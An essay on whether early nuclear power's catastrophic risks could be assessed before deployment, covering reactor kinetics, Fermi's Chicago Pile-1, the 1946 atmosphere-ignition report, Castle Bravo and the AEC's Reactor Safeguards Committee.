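# Can a technology's catastrophic potential be assessed before it exists? The evidence of early nuclear power

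## The question, and the reactor physics behind the history

Pre-deployment analysis is the study of how a technology could cause harm, done before the technology goes into general use. People disagree about how much it can achieve. Early nuclear power is a good case to study because the predictions were written down and later events tested them. From 1942 onwards, physicists, engineers and government committees analysed possible reactor accidents, and for more than a decade they had no serious public disaster to learn from.

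"Could this go catastrophically wrong?" is really four questions, and the same person can answer one of them well and another badly:

1. What is the worst outcome?
2. By what mechanism would it come about?
3. How likely is it?
4. Which safeguards would work?

An engineer may know quite accurately how much radioactive material a plant holds but have no idea whether it will escape once in a century or once in a million years.

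The timing of an assessment also matters. Before anyone has built a device, assessors have only theory and analogy. Once a first device exists but before it is deployed, engineers can measure it and even destroy a copy on purpose. Before scaling up, when the plan is to build many large machines near cities, assessors also have the operating record of a few small ones. The evidence improves at each stage, but a mistake would usually endanger more people.

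Some claim that physics and careful thought can reveal a new technology's dangers in advance, and others that people can learn those dangers only by using it. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an essay that accompanies a book on the risks of advanced AI, argues for the first view using Enrico Fermi's 1942 reactor. The reactor had almost no visible safety measures, and the essay credits its harmless run to Fermi's understanding of the chain reaction before he started it. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL), where American engineers tested reactors in the 1950s, comes closer to the second view in its own history, which says that nuclear hazards would remain speculation unless scientists began to measure what accidents did. This is a weaker claim than saying that people can learn only through use, because testing a reactor in an empty desert is very different from putting it into general use.

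Judging who was right about reactors takes some physics, though not a great deal.

### The chain reaction and the late neutrons

A reactor runs on fission. A neutron enters the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus splits into two lighter ones, and the split releases energy and two or three neutrons. If these neutrons split more nuclei, the process can sustain itself as a chain reaction. Each fission yields about 200 million electronvolts, according to the US Department of Energy's training handbook *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* (1993), while burning an atom of carbon yields about four electronvolts.

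Only 0.72 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which slow neutrons split far more readily than fast ones. The neutrons therefore have to slow down before they escape from the reactor, according to Macmillan Learning's textbook chapter *Nuclear Power*. Most designs surround the fuel with a moderator such as graphite or water, and the neutrons slow down as they collide with its light atoms. Operators limit the reaction with control rods, which contain a material that absorbs neutrons.

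Control of a reactor depends on the multiplication factor, k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. If k is exactly 1, the reactor is critical, which is its normal state when running at steady power. If k is above 1, the power grows exponentially.

Suppose a neutron in a large reactor takes about a thousandth of a second to cause the next fission, and k is 1.001. A thousand generations then pass every second, so the power rises each second by a factor of 1.001 to the thousandth power, or about 2.7. In ten seconds it rises about 22,000-fold, which is too fast for anyone to control by hand.

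Real reactors are much easier to control than this because a few of the neutrons arrive late. Most are prompt neutrons, which appear almost at the instant of fission. But some of the fragments of split atoms emit a neutron later, when they decay, with half-lives that range from about a quarter of a second to almost a minute. These delayed neutrons make up only 0.65 percent of the total for uranium-235, but they matter because their delays are so much longer than the thousandth of a second between generations of prompt neutrons. Averaged over all neutrons, the delays in the handbook's table add about 0.08 second to the time between generations, which makes the chain reaction about eighty times slower.

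The handbook gives a formula for the result. While k is only a little above 1, the time T in which power multiplies by e (about 2.718) is

T = (β − ρ) / (λρ)

where β is the delayed fraction, ρ is the reactivity, equal to (k − 1)/k, and λ is the rate at which the parents of the delayed neutrons decay, about 0.1 per second while power is rising. With k at 1.0025 and β at 0.0070, T comes to 18 seconds. Without delayed neutrons, and with a thousandth of a second between generations, it would be 0.4 second. A thousandfold rise takes about two minutes in the one case and under three seconds in the other, and two minutes is long enough for a person to notice and do something.

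As ρ approaches β, the reaction depends less and less on the late neutrons, so T shrinks towards zero and this protection disappears. A reactor that can sustain the chain reaction on prompt neutrons alone is prompt critical, and its power can multiply within a fraction of a second. For uranium-235 the margin between critical and prompt critical is the same 0.65 percent. For plutonium-239 it is only about 0.2 percent. A power reactor makes plutonium as it burns uranium, so its margin narrows in service, from 0.70 to 0.55 percent in the handbook's example. The neutrons' behaviour does not change abruptly at prompt critical. DOE treats it as a convenient mark for the change from a slow time scale to a fast one, and warns that a reactor that even approaches it is likely to suffer damage.

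### A thousandfold in 0.7 second

*The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper by McCullough, Mills and Teller for the 1955 Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, calculates how fast power rises once prompt neutrons alone can sustain the chain reaction. All three sat on the committee that advised the US government on reactor hazards. The e-folding time, in which power multiplies by e, equals the neutron generation time divided by the excess reactivity above prompt critical. They assumed a generation time of one millisecond for a large reactor and an excess of 0.01, a value they thought reasonable for purposes of discussion. This gives an e-folding time of 0.1 second. Power therefore rises roughly a thousandfold in seven e-folding times, or 0.7 second, since e to the seventh is about 1,100.

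Other types of reactor have shorter generation times, and the same division gives more alarming figures:

| Type of reactor | Generation time | e-folding time at an excess of 0.01 | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, slow neutrons | 1 millisecond | 0.1 second | 0.7 second |
| Small, slow neutrons | 0.1 millisecond | 0.01 second | 0.07 second |
| Fast neutrons | 1 microsecond | 0.0001 second | 0.0007 second |

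The bottom row is partly unrealistic, as McCullough and colleagues pointed out, because control rods take time to move. In a fast reactor, the accident would be over before ordinary controls could add anything close to 0.01. They concluded that analysts should study how quickly reactivity could enter a given machine rather than how much was available in total. Start-up worried them most. With only a weak neutron source, the power is at first so low that operators might pull the rods far past the critical point before it comes near its normal range.

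The exponential rise eventually stops. Hot uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons than cold, and in a large reactor with its fuel in lumps this lowers the reactivity by about one part in 100,000 for each degree Celsius. Cancelling an excess reactivity of 0.01 would therefore take about a thousand degrees of heating. Heating the moderator can also help, but heat takes nearly a minute to cross four inches of graphite, and by then the runaway is over. If heating does not stop the rise, parts of the reactor melt or vaporise, which ends the chain reaction.

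In a few designs, heating raises the reactivity instead of lowering it, and the runaway feeds itself. It was often unclear which way a particular reactor would go. INL's *Imagining the Worst*, a chapter on the accident scenarios of the 1950s, lists among the questions for which scientists had few answers whether a rising temperature encourages or discourages the chain reaction. The formula for the start of a runaway was therefore reliable, but predictions of how a given reactor would behave a moment later might not be, which gives some support to each of the two opposed claims.

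A runaway is also not a bomb explosion. *Effect Of "Runaway" Reactors*, a newspaper report of August 1955 on the Geneva paper, likened a runaway reactor to an atom bomb, and *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* describes a very narrow margin between a reactor and a nuclear explosion. McCullough and colleagues called the comparison very misleading. A bomb uses fast neutrons in highly concentrated material, so an immense number of fissions occur before it flies apart. A typical power reactor has dilute fuel and slow neutrons, and it wrecks itself after releasing a tiny share of the energy it contains. Even for the worst kind, a fast reactor with highly enriched fuel, they expected pieces to move at a few metres per second and compared the violence to a car accident. They judged that the runaway by itself was no serious hazard to people off the site.

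### The poison in the core

The danger to the public comes from fission products, the radioactive fragments that build up in the fuel. McCullough and colleagues compared a reactor to a factory that makes both explosives and virulent poison, though they admitted the comparison was crude.

Their example was a reactor producing 250,000 kilowatts of heat, enough for about 60,000 kilowatts of electricity. In a year it makes about 100 kilograms of fission products. Spread evenly, these could contaminate a layer of air one kilometre deep and 1,000 kilometres on a side to the limit then permitted for breathing. One day after shutdown, the core would still hold some 300 million curies, as much radioactivity as 300 tons of radium. People cannot sense even a lethal level of radiation, and an injury may not show for years.

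These numbers could be calculated without an accident, because they follow from the energy of a fission and the power of the plant. They set an upper bound on the worst outcome, but a very loose one, since air does not mix evenly over a million square kilometres and a wrecked reactor does not release everything it holds. The three men did not claim to know how much would escape or in what form. They did think that an accident that killed nobody might still force the evacuation of a large city.

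### Why switching off is not enough

Inserting the control rods stops the chain reaction within seconds. It does nothing to the fission products already in the fuel, which go on decaying and giving off heat. About 7 percent of the energy of fission appears in this delayed way. For a reactor that has run for a long time, McCullough and colleagues gave the decay heat as

P = 0.07 × P₀ × t^(−0.2)

where P₀ is the normal power and t is the time since shutdown in seconds, from one second onwards. The exponent is what causes the trouble. A single radioactive substance decays exponentially, but a mixture of many, some short-lived and some long-lived, fades much more slowly. The formula gives 7 percent of normal power after one second, 1.8 percent after a quarter of an hour and 0.7 percent after a day. DOE has somewhat lower figures, 5 to 6 percent at shutdown and less than 1 percent after about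 an hour. The difference hardly matters for safety. In the 250,000-kilowatt reactor of the Geneva paper, 0.7 percent is still some 1,700 kilowatts, inside a core that may have lost its cooling.

If nothing carries that heat away, the fuel melts. This is a meltdown, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Full-Text Glossary* calls a core melt accident. A broken pipe or failed pump can cause one without a runaway, even in a reactor that has shut down properly. McCullough and colleagues gave the example of fuel elements from the Materials Testing Reactor, an American research reactor, which would melt by themselves if removed just after operation and left in air, though probably not if they went straight into water. A meltdown is slower than a runaway and leaves time for people to intervene, so the paper could suggest remedies such as gravity-fed cooling water, connections through which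 firefighters could force water in, or a spare set of pumps with its own power supply and piping.

Larger reactors produce more decay heat. The glossary lists a 2005 design that produces 4,500,000 kilowatts of heat, eighteen times as much as the Geneva example, and by the same formula its decay heat after a day would be over 30,000 kilowatts. A reactor that has just shut down therefore still depends on machinery that can break. In a typical boiling-water reactor, as the NRC describes it, large pumps run on electricity from the public grid. If the grid fails, other pumps take over, powered by diesel generators on the site or steam from the core.

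Melting or a runaway can also start chemical reactions. The Geneva paper warned that in an air-cooled graphite reactor, hot uranium and graphite could catch fire and send fission products out through the exhaust. If molten uranium met water, a reaction could release more energy than the runaway before it, but the three men wrote that it was not clearly known whether this would happen violently.

### Containment and the reactor-year

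Which safeguards can work depends on the mechanism of the accident. If a runaway resembled an atomic bomb, no building could hold it and distance would be the only protection. Because McCullough and colleagues expected little mechanical violence outside the reactor's shield, they could recommend a gas-tight building around the whole machine. This is now called containment, a strong and nearly leak-tight structure meant to keep the fission products in after everything else has failed. In the boiling-water plant that NRC describes, the walls are concrete and steel, three to five feet thick. The argument for containment depends on the estimate of the pressure inside. The Geneva paper put this at a few atmospheres with suitable cooling, but that figure depended directly on the chemistry of uranium and water, which was unsettled.

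Physics is least useful for estimating how likely an accident is. The rate can't be derived from physical laws alone, because it depends on valves, welds, wiring and tired operators. Engineers state accident rates per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year, so 50 reactors running for 20 years make 1,000 reactor-years. At one serious accident per 10,000 reactor-years, a country with 100 reactors should expect one per century, and a world with 1,000 should expect one per decade. A short record without accidents is weak evidence that the rate is low. Even if the true rate were one accident per 50 reactor-years, there would be about a 13 percent chance of no accidents in the first 100 reactor-years.

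## Predictions made before the first devices, 1942 to 1946

Physicists made their first predictions about nuclear accidents during the Second World War, before anyone had a working reactor or bomb. Some were almost exactly right, but others, sometimes by the same people, missed something important.

### How Fermi's group knew when the pile would go critical

Chicago Pile-1 was a reactor, then called a "pile", that Enrico Fermi's group built in a squash court at the University of Chicago in the autumn of 1942. They stacked graphite bricks, many of them holding lumps of uranium or uranium oxide. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), a wartime report that stayed secret until 1951, explains how the group predicted when the chain reaction would sustain itself.

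They started with piles that were too small to go critical. They built thirty of these, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), a history based largely on interviews with people who were there. In a typical test they put a neutron source at the bottom of a square column of uranium and graphite and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out towards the top. The more the lattice multiplied neutrons, the more slowly they thinned out. The multiplication factor follows from

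k = 1 + L² × (2π²/a² − 1/b²)

where a is the effective width of the column, b is the height over which the neutron intensity falls by a factor of e, and L is a measure of how far a neutron travels before a nucleus absorbs it. One column had an effective width of 257 centimetres. If its lattice had merely replaced the neutrons it absorbed, b would have been about 58 centimetres. The group measured 64.5 centimetres, and with L² at 666 square centimetres this gives a k of 1.039. With poorer graphite they got 1.032, and with uranium metal instead of oxide about 1.07.

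These values are for an infinite lattice. A real pile loses neutrons through its surface, but a larger pile loses a smaller share of them. A pile goes critical at the size where its surplus of neutrons just equals the loss.

The group checked this prediction as they built the pile. Every night they left indium foil near its centre, and every morning they measured the radioactivity that neutrons had induced in the foil. This measurement, A, would become infinite at the critical size, which made it hard to extrapolate. Fermi therefore plotted R²/A, where R is the pile's effective radius. As the pile grows, this ratio would stay constant in a lattice with a k of exactly 1, but in a lattice that multiplies neutrons it falls, reaching zero when the pile goes critical.

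| Layers completed | Activity of the foil, A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | rises without limit | – |

A straight line through the values for layers 36 and 45 reaches zero at about layer 53. A line through the values for layers 51 and 54 reaches zero at about layer 56, where the pile went critical. The earlier extrapolation erred on the safe side, because anyone relying on it would have taken precautions earlier than necessary. Well before the critical layer, the group inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into the pile and removed them once a day to take measurements. They stopped building at layer 57.

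The original design was much less accurate, so the daily measurements mattered at least as much as the theory. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official history of 1945, the pile went critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The designers had deliberately allowed a margin, but Fermi also concluded that the small piles had given values of k about 0.003 or 0.004 too low. This error was in the dangerous direction, because a pile with a higher k than expected goes critical sooner than expected. A rough calculation from Fermi's figures suggests that if the builders had trusted the plan and stacked all of the roughly 75 layers, the full sphere with every absorber removed would have had an excess reactivity of between half a percent and one percent, which is close to prompt critical or beyond it.

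### The run on 2 December

With the pile complete, George Weil pulled out the last cadmium rod in steps while Fermi watched the instruments. After each early step, Fermi pointed to the level where the recording pen would settle, and he was right each time. Shortly before lunch, an automatic rod slammed into the pile because the group had set its trigger too low. In the afternoon, Fermi asked Weil to pull the rod out another foot. He told Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago project, that this time the trace would climb without leveling off, and it did.

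*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* describes the reaction as doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes, which is 14 doublings, or a rise of about 16,000-fold. The sources don't support so exact a figure. The 28 minutes run from 3:25 to 3:53 p.m., but the U.S. Department of Energy notes that the accepted starting time is now 3:36, which leaves 17 minutes. Fermi put the rate at one doubling a minute with all the cadmium out. This is close to the 68 seconds that the formula for delayed neutrons gives for a k of 1.0006. Depending on the figures used, the rise was anywhere from a few hundredfold to more than a hundred-thousandfold.

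The pile's first run ended at about half a watt. According to Fermi's report, the automatic safety device stopped the reaction, but according to the Department of Energy's history, Fermi ordered the emergency rod in. Ten days later the group ran the pile at about 200 watts. They went no higher because the radiation would have endangered people in and around the building.

### Did understanding make it safe?

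Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares credit Fermi's understanding, not any procedure, in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an essay that accompanies their book. In their account, Fermi knew about prompt and delayed neutrons, took k to 1.0006, and did not pull the rod any further because he knew what would happen if he did.

When Chicago Pile-1 first ran on 2 December 1942, Fermi could predict the result of each step in advance. He reported a reproduction factor of 1.0006 with all the cadmium removed, so the operators had no more cadmium to withdraw to raise the reactivity further. The pile could not have become prompt critical that afternoon unless some unknown effect had raised its reactivity about tenfold. Its builders had ensured this by stopping one layer past the critical size.

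Fermi's team also prepared several ways to stop the reaction. Any one of the cadmium strips was enough to shut the pile down. The safety rods would go in within about two seconds if any of three detectors registered too many neutrons. Norman Hilberry stood ready with an axe to cut the rope that held up another rod, and three men waited on a platform above the pile to flood it with a cadmium solution. Everyone rehearsed beforehand. Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson could have started the reaction themselves the night before the experiment, but they locked the rods and waited for the others. The engineers who built the controls wrote in an appendix to Fermi's report that they had made the system so elaborate because of their "initial lack of knowledge" about the pile.

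Yudkowsky and Soares concede that Fermi could have been wrong. They write that if an unknown effect had raised k to 1.02 faster than a person could respond, it would have left a "Chicago Exclusion Zone". This may overstate the damage. The danger to the public comes from fission products, as McCullough, Mills and Teller later argued. A new pile running at half a watt held almost none, so low power limited the worst outcome whether or not Fermi's theory was correct.

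In 1934 Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought he had made new, heavier elements. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, he had in fact split the atom, but nobody realised this for about five years, by which time he had won a Nobel Prize for the supposed new elements. His confidence in 1942 was better founded because he had already experimented with thirty small piles.

The choice of site was a separate risk. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, recalled in a memoir excerpted in *He was invited by Compton* (2025) that the experiment was planned for the Argonne Forest, some fifteen miles outside Chicago, until labour troubles delayed construction there. Compton moved it into the city without telling Groves or the committee above him, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. He did not ask the university's president either, and explains in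 UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction* that the president could only have said no, which would have been wrong. He expected "ample time for adjustments" if the physics was right. Compton judged the risk while also wanting the result. The experiment succeeded, but one harmless run is little evidence of whether the risk was worth taking.

### The reassurance of 1940

Two years earlier, in 1940, *Scientific American* had published a one-page article by J. Harrington, "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", which used experimental evidence to argue the opposite. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, discusses it in his post *Don't Worry*. Newspapers had been asking whether the uranium experiments at Columbia University might blow up New York. Harrington answered by citing a French experiment on a large mass of uranium under water. Some of the neutrons from fission split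 further nuclei, but most were too fast to do so, and the reaction died out. The French physicists warned that this might be true only of their own arrangement, but Harrington reported that most scientists thought it very likely true in general.

The experiment correctly showed that k was below 1 for one arrangement of uranium and water, but it did not show that a runaway was impossible. That would require k to be below 1 for every arrangement that anyone could build. Engineers could change the conditions by slowing the neutrons down with very pure graphite, which gives a reactor, or by using a material that fast neutrons split readily, which gives a bomb. As Sandberg puts it, the natural state of a material is a poor guide to what technology can do with it.

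Harrington's mistake was to extrapolate from a single result with no reason to think that it covered the cases people feared. Fermi also extrapolated from small experiments, but he changed essentially only the size of the pile. He had a theory of how the neutron multiplication factor, k, depends on size, and he checked it every morning as the pile grew.

### Hanford and the value of spare room

The next extrapolation was from half a watt to full production. The army committed itself on 1 December 1942, the day before the Chicago run, when Groves wrote to the chemical company DuPont to authorise the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington state. In a recollection published by the Nuclear Museum, a DuPont veteran said the plan had sounded heretical to chemists that November, because they were to make a new element by the pound when micrograms would have seemed reasonable.

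The B reactor, the first of the large reactors, started up in September 1944. It went critical as expected and ran for some hours at rising power. Then its reactivity fell, and the reactor shut down even though the operators withdrew the control rods to compensate. Some hours later it restarted, and then its power fell again.

The cause was xenon-135. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135 with a half-life of under seven hours, and xenon-135 absorbs slow neutrons more strongly than any other known nucleus. It builds up over hours and decays with a half-life of about nine hours, which explains why the reactor revived. Physicists knew that some fission products would absorb neutrons, but nobody had measured this one. Chicago Pile-1 could not have revealed it because the pile ran at half a watt for only a few minutes and produced almost no xenon.

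But DuPont's engineers had given the reactor many more fuel channels than the physicists' design required. Fuel in the extra channels produced enough neutrons to overcome the xenon, and the reactor ran. The engineers had not foreseen the xenon problem, but had added the channels as a margin because they assumed, from long experience with chemical plants, that something would turn out worse than calculated.

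A margin of this kind protects against errors that nobody has thought of, which analysis of known mechanisms cannot do, but it works in only one direction. Spare fuel channels help if the reactor turns out to have too little reactivity, but would not have helped if an unknown effect had added reactivity. Xenon was a benign surprise because it shut the reactor down and left everyone time to think. In Chicago, the designers had also made the pile bigger than they thought necessary, but there k was higher than predicted, so the extra size was the part that needed watching.

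### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942 a small group of theorists met at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) names Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber among them. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a fission bomb would make hydrogen in the air and water fuse, and that the energy released would spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere.

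Bethe immediately dismissed the idea that a nuclear weapon could set the planet on fire. According to the writer Pearl Buck, Compton wanted all work on the bomb stopped if there was even a slight chance of this. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* repeats the remark attributed to him, that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk.

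The calculation survives in report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates to see whether production exceeded loss at any temperature.

The gain comes mainly from nitrogen. When two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough they can fuse and release energy. Nobody had measured how often this happens, so the three men adopted a policy of exaggerating the danger wherever they were unsure. In their most pessimistic version, every collision in which two nuclei touch leads to a reaction, and every reaction yields 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The gain per nitrogen nucleus is then

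0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond

where T is the temperature in MeV. (Physicists often state very high temperatures as energies, and 1 MeV is nearly 12 billion degrees.) At 10 MeV the gain is about 1.3 MeV per microsecond.

Hot nuclei share their energy with the electrons around them, and a fast electron gives off radiation when it passes close to a nucleus. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes from the heated region. Konopinski and his colleagues found that this loss was greater than the energy gain at every temperature they considered.

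The ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, was the one thing that worried them. The safety factor fell rapidly as the temperature rose, partly because at very high temperatures the electrons stay much cooler than the nuclei and so radiate less. Just beyond 10 MeV it was down to about 1.6.

Two further arguments supported this one. First, to start the reaction, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature, which would require the complete fission of over a thousand tonnes of fissile material. The bombs of 1945 contained tens of kilograms at most. Second, if the burning region did grow to a few hundred metres, the radiation would begin to collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off even more of their energy, which would quench the reaction.

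Konopinski, Marvin and Teller's conclusion was more guarded than later retellings suggest. They wrote that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but left open a distant possibility that some less simple kind of burning could maintain itself. They added that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through the shock to the ground and the radioactivity in the air. They thought further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experiments behind it.

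The report dates from 1946, after the first nuclear test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945. Sandberg and a listing by the Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences give April 1946, and other copies carry a date in August. By either date the United States had already exploded at least three atomic bombs, two of them over cities. *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions* (Tallinn, 2015), which calls the report probably the first research into a risk to humanity's existence, wrongly dates it to six months before the first test, as does Hackaday.

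The analysis was older than the report. In a 1991 interview, quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe recalled that Teller had put Konopinski on the problem at Los Alamos and that the work settled the question. So the people who built the bomb assessed this danger in advance, and they were right. The version outsiders can read today was written after the event, and it is not clear how much of its argument anyone had on paper in July 1945.

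### Castle Bravo, and arguments that may be flawed

The safety factor of 1.6 looks small given how far off a yield prediction was eight years later. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

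The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would yield tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily, but they treated lithium-7 as inert. The fast neutrons in the explosion broke lithium-7 apart as well, producing more tritium. The designers missed this second source even though Konopinski had suggested using tritium at the same Berkeley meeting in 1942. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that this was a serious experiment in a hard science, with stakes that everyone understood.

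LA-602's safety factor of 1.6 was somewhat more reassuring than it seems, even though specialists could be wrong about a bomb's yield by a factor of two to four. The predicted yield for Bravo was a best estimate, which could miss in either direction. The 1.6 was a worst case, calculated after Konopinski and his colleagues had chosen the most dangerous assumption at every doubtful step, and it applied only at a temperature that no bomb could produce in a large enough volume of air. A missed reaction would have had to overcome the safety factor, the pessimistic assumptions and the difficulty of heating enough air.

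Ord and colleagues give a general way to think about such cases. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe *if its argument is right*. Suppose this is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the reported figure and accounts for almost all of the total risk.

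One in a thousand is a reasonable guess for the chance that a scientific argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals faced the scrutiny that leading journals do, they would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred. Errors can lie in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the arithmetic. The Castle Bravo error was in the model, because the physics of lithium was accessible but the designers left out a reaction.

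"Probing the Improbable" uses the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva as its test case, but the flaw it describes in most detail concerns an older particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Physicists had calculated a chance of less than two in a billion per year that the Brookhaven machine would create a form of matter able to consume the Earth. The calculation took about thirty steps. Even if each step had only one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3 percent. The reasoning did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, which is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. The collider had run for five years before anyone published a correction, which left the estimated risk very low.

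For the same reason, extremely small probabilities are almost uninformative. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a physicist's remark that the odds of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider were below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. The figure can only mean that the disaster is impossible if the physicist is right about the physics.

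A critic could object that every argument might be flawed, so by this reasoning it seems that nothing could ever count as safe, including dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody has a plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil would destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. I find this answer adequate for pencils, but it exposes the method's weak point. The result depends on P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, and they admit that we have very little idea what value to give it. For the atmosphere it was surely small, since a mistake in the calculation would not by itself make air burn. The formula shows that we can't take a safety report's tiny probability at face value, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

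A second, independent argument makes an assessment less vulnerable to a single mistake. LA-602 did well in this respect, because it set limits on the size of the bomb and on the spread of the burning as well as comparing gains and losses. Ord and colleagues also recommend testing a model on smaller and more common events. Fermi could do this every morning with a piece of foil. The atmosphere could not be ignited on a small scale, so the closest substitute was to measure how often fast nitrogen nuclei react with each other, the experiment that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller asked for.

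## The Reactor Safeguards Committee: safety without trial and error, 1947 to 1955

In 1942 Arthur Compton decided more or less alone that a reactor could run in the middle of Chicago, and he badly wanted the experiment to go ahead. In June 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the wartime bomb project, set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee of outside experts whose job was to raise objections. The physicist Edward Teller was its chairman. Congress had made atomic energy a government monopoly the year before. The AEC owned every reactor in the country, so it alone was responsible for their safety.

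Teller later recalled that the committee was about as popular as a traffic cop, and that some of his friends called it the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, shows that the AEC also limited the committee to advising on technical hazards, while the commissioners decided whether a project was worth its risks. In July 1953 the AEC formed the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) by merging the committee with a second one, which had studied the population, property values, water and earthquake risk around proposed sites. In 1955 the ACRS's members came from universities, chemical companies, an insurance company and the Weather Bureau.

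### Trials on paper

Teller thought that reactors could not become safe the way cars and aeroplanes had, through manufacturers learning from accidents. The harm from each of those accidents was tolerable. A mistake in a car might kill between one and ten people, and one in an aeroplane perhaps 150. But a mistake that released a reactor's radioactive contents in the wrong place could endanger a whole city, so he wrote that "the trials had to be on paper".

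The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and to design equipment that would guarantee it could not happen. Its members then tried to think of a plausible accident worse than any the designers had discussed, and if they could, they judged the analysis inadequate. Mazuzan and Walker claim that no major industry had tried to foresee its accidents this way before.

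The committee's first engineer told Teller that safeguards should be based on experience, not theory, and that nobody could establish them for machines as new as reactors. He resigned after the first meeting, officially because he was too busy.

He had a point, because the procedure could deal only with accidents that a designer or reviewer thought of. Reviewers in 1943 would have had no particular reason to ask about the xenon that shut down the first large Hanford reactor a year later. But on his view, the AEC could only run its first reactors without safeguards or not run them at all, since safeguards need experience and experience comes only from running reactors. The committee's procedure at least gave designers a reason to be pessimistic, since they could lose their approval by leaving out a bad accident. It also required only one designer or reviewer to think of the danger.

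By 1951 the AEC had turned the procedure into a standard document, the hazards summary report. Designers had to describe the reactor and how they would run it, list every feature they knew to be dangerous, and give the experiments, calculations and assumptions behind their assessment. They also had to estimate how much radioactive material a failure would release and what damage it would do. They supplied data on the site's drainage, earthquakes, weather and population, and listed any important factories or public services within the danger radius. AEC staff read the report first, and the committee called in the designers if the reactor was a new type or raised a major issue.

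### A reactor on a campus

North Carolina State College wanted to build a reactor on a busy campus, where it could not rely on distance for safety. The AEC was keen to promote what would be the world's first civilian reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, but the committee first wanted answers about runaway reactions, fire, earthquakes, sabotage and everyday leaks.

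The college chose a water boiler reactor, in which the uranium is dissolved in water. When the liquid heats up and forms bubbles, it becomes less dense, more neutrons escape, and the reactivity falls. People believed this made the reactor "student-proof". The designers added interlocks, which block unsafe combinations of actions, and very dense concrete shielding that would also make sabotage harder.

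The college could not commit its money without early approval, but it did not yet have a complete design. The AEC therefore split the decision in two. Once the college had dealt with the most important safety questions, the AEC agreed to supply enriched uranium, and construction could begin. The AEC delivered the fuel only after the college had settled the remaining questions and the reactor had passed a final inspection. The reactor went critical in September 1953.

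The AEC later licensed power stations in much the same way, with a construction permit followed by an operating licence. Holding back the fuel gave it leverage, because a reactor without fuel is harmless. But by the second decision the owner had already paid for the building, so refusing permission was expensive. This mattered less for a small research reactor than it would for a power station.

### One in a million at Hanford

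The committee's hardest case was the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford, which were already running. By 1950 its members had become alarmed that newly recognised hazards might cause a more powerful runaway there than anyone had imagined. According to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, they noted that other technologies routinely used probabilities to assess risk, and said they would no longer be concerned if someone could show that the chance of a disaster was only one in a million.

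General Electric, which ran Hanford for the AEC, could not show this. The company was confident that it had not underestimated the consequences of an accident, but it had too little operating experience and computing power to estimate the probability.

General Electric could not have shown from the operating record alone that its reactors met the target. If the committee meant one disaster per million reactor-years, the company would have needed about three million reactor-years without a disaster to be 95 percent confident of meeting it. Hanford's few reactors had run for perhaps twenty at most. Twenty reactor-years without a disaster rule out, at the same confidence, only rates higher than about one in seven reactor-years.

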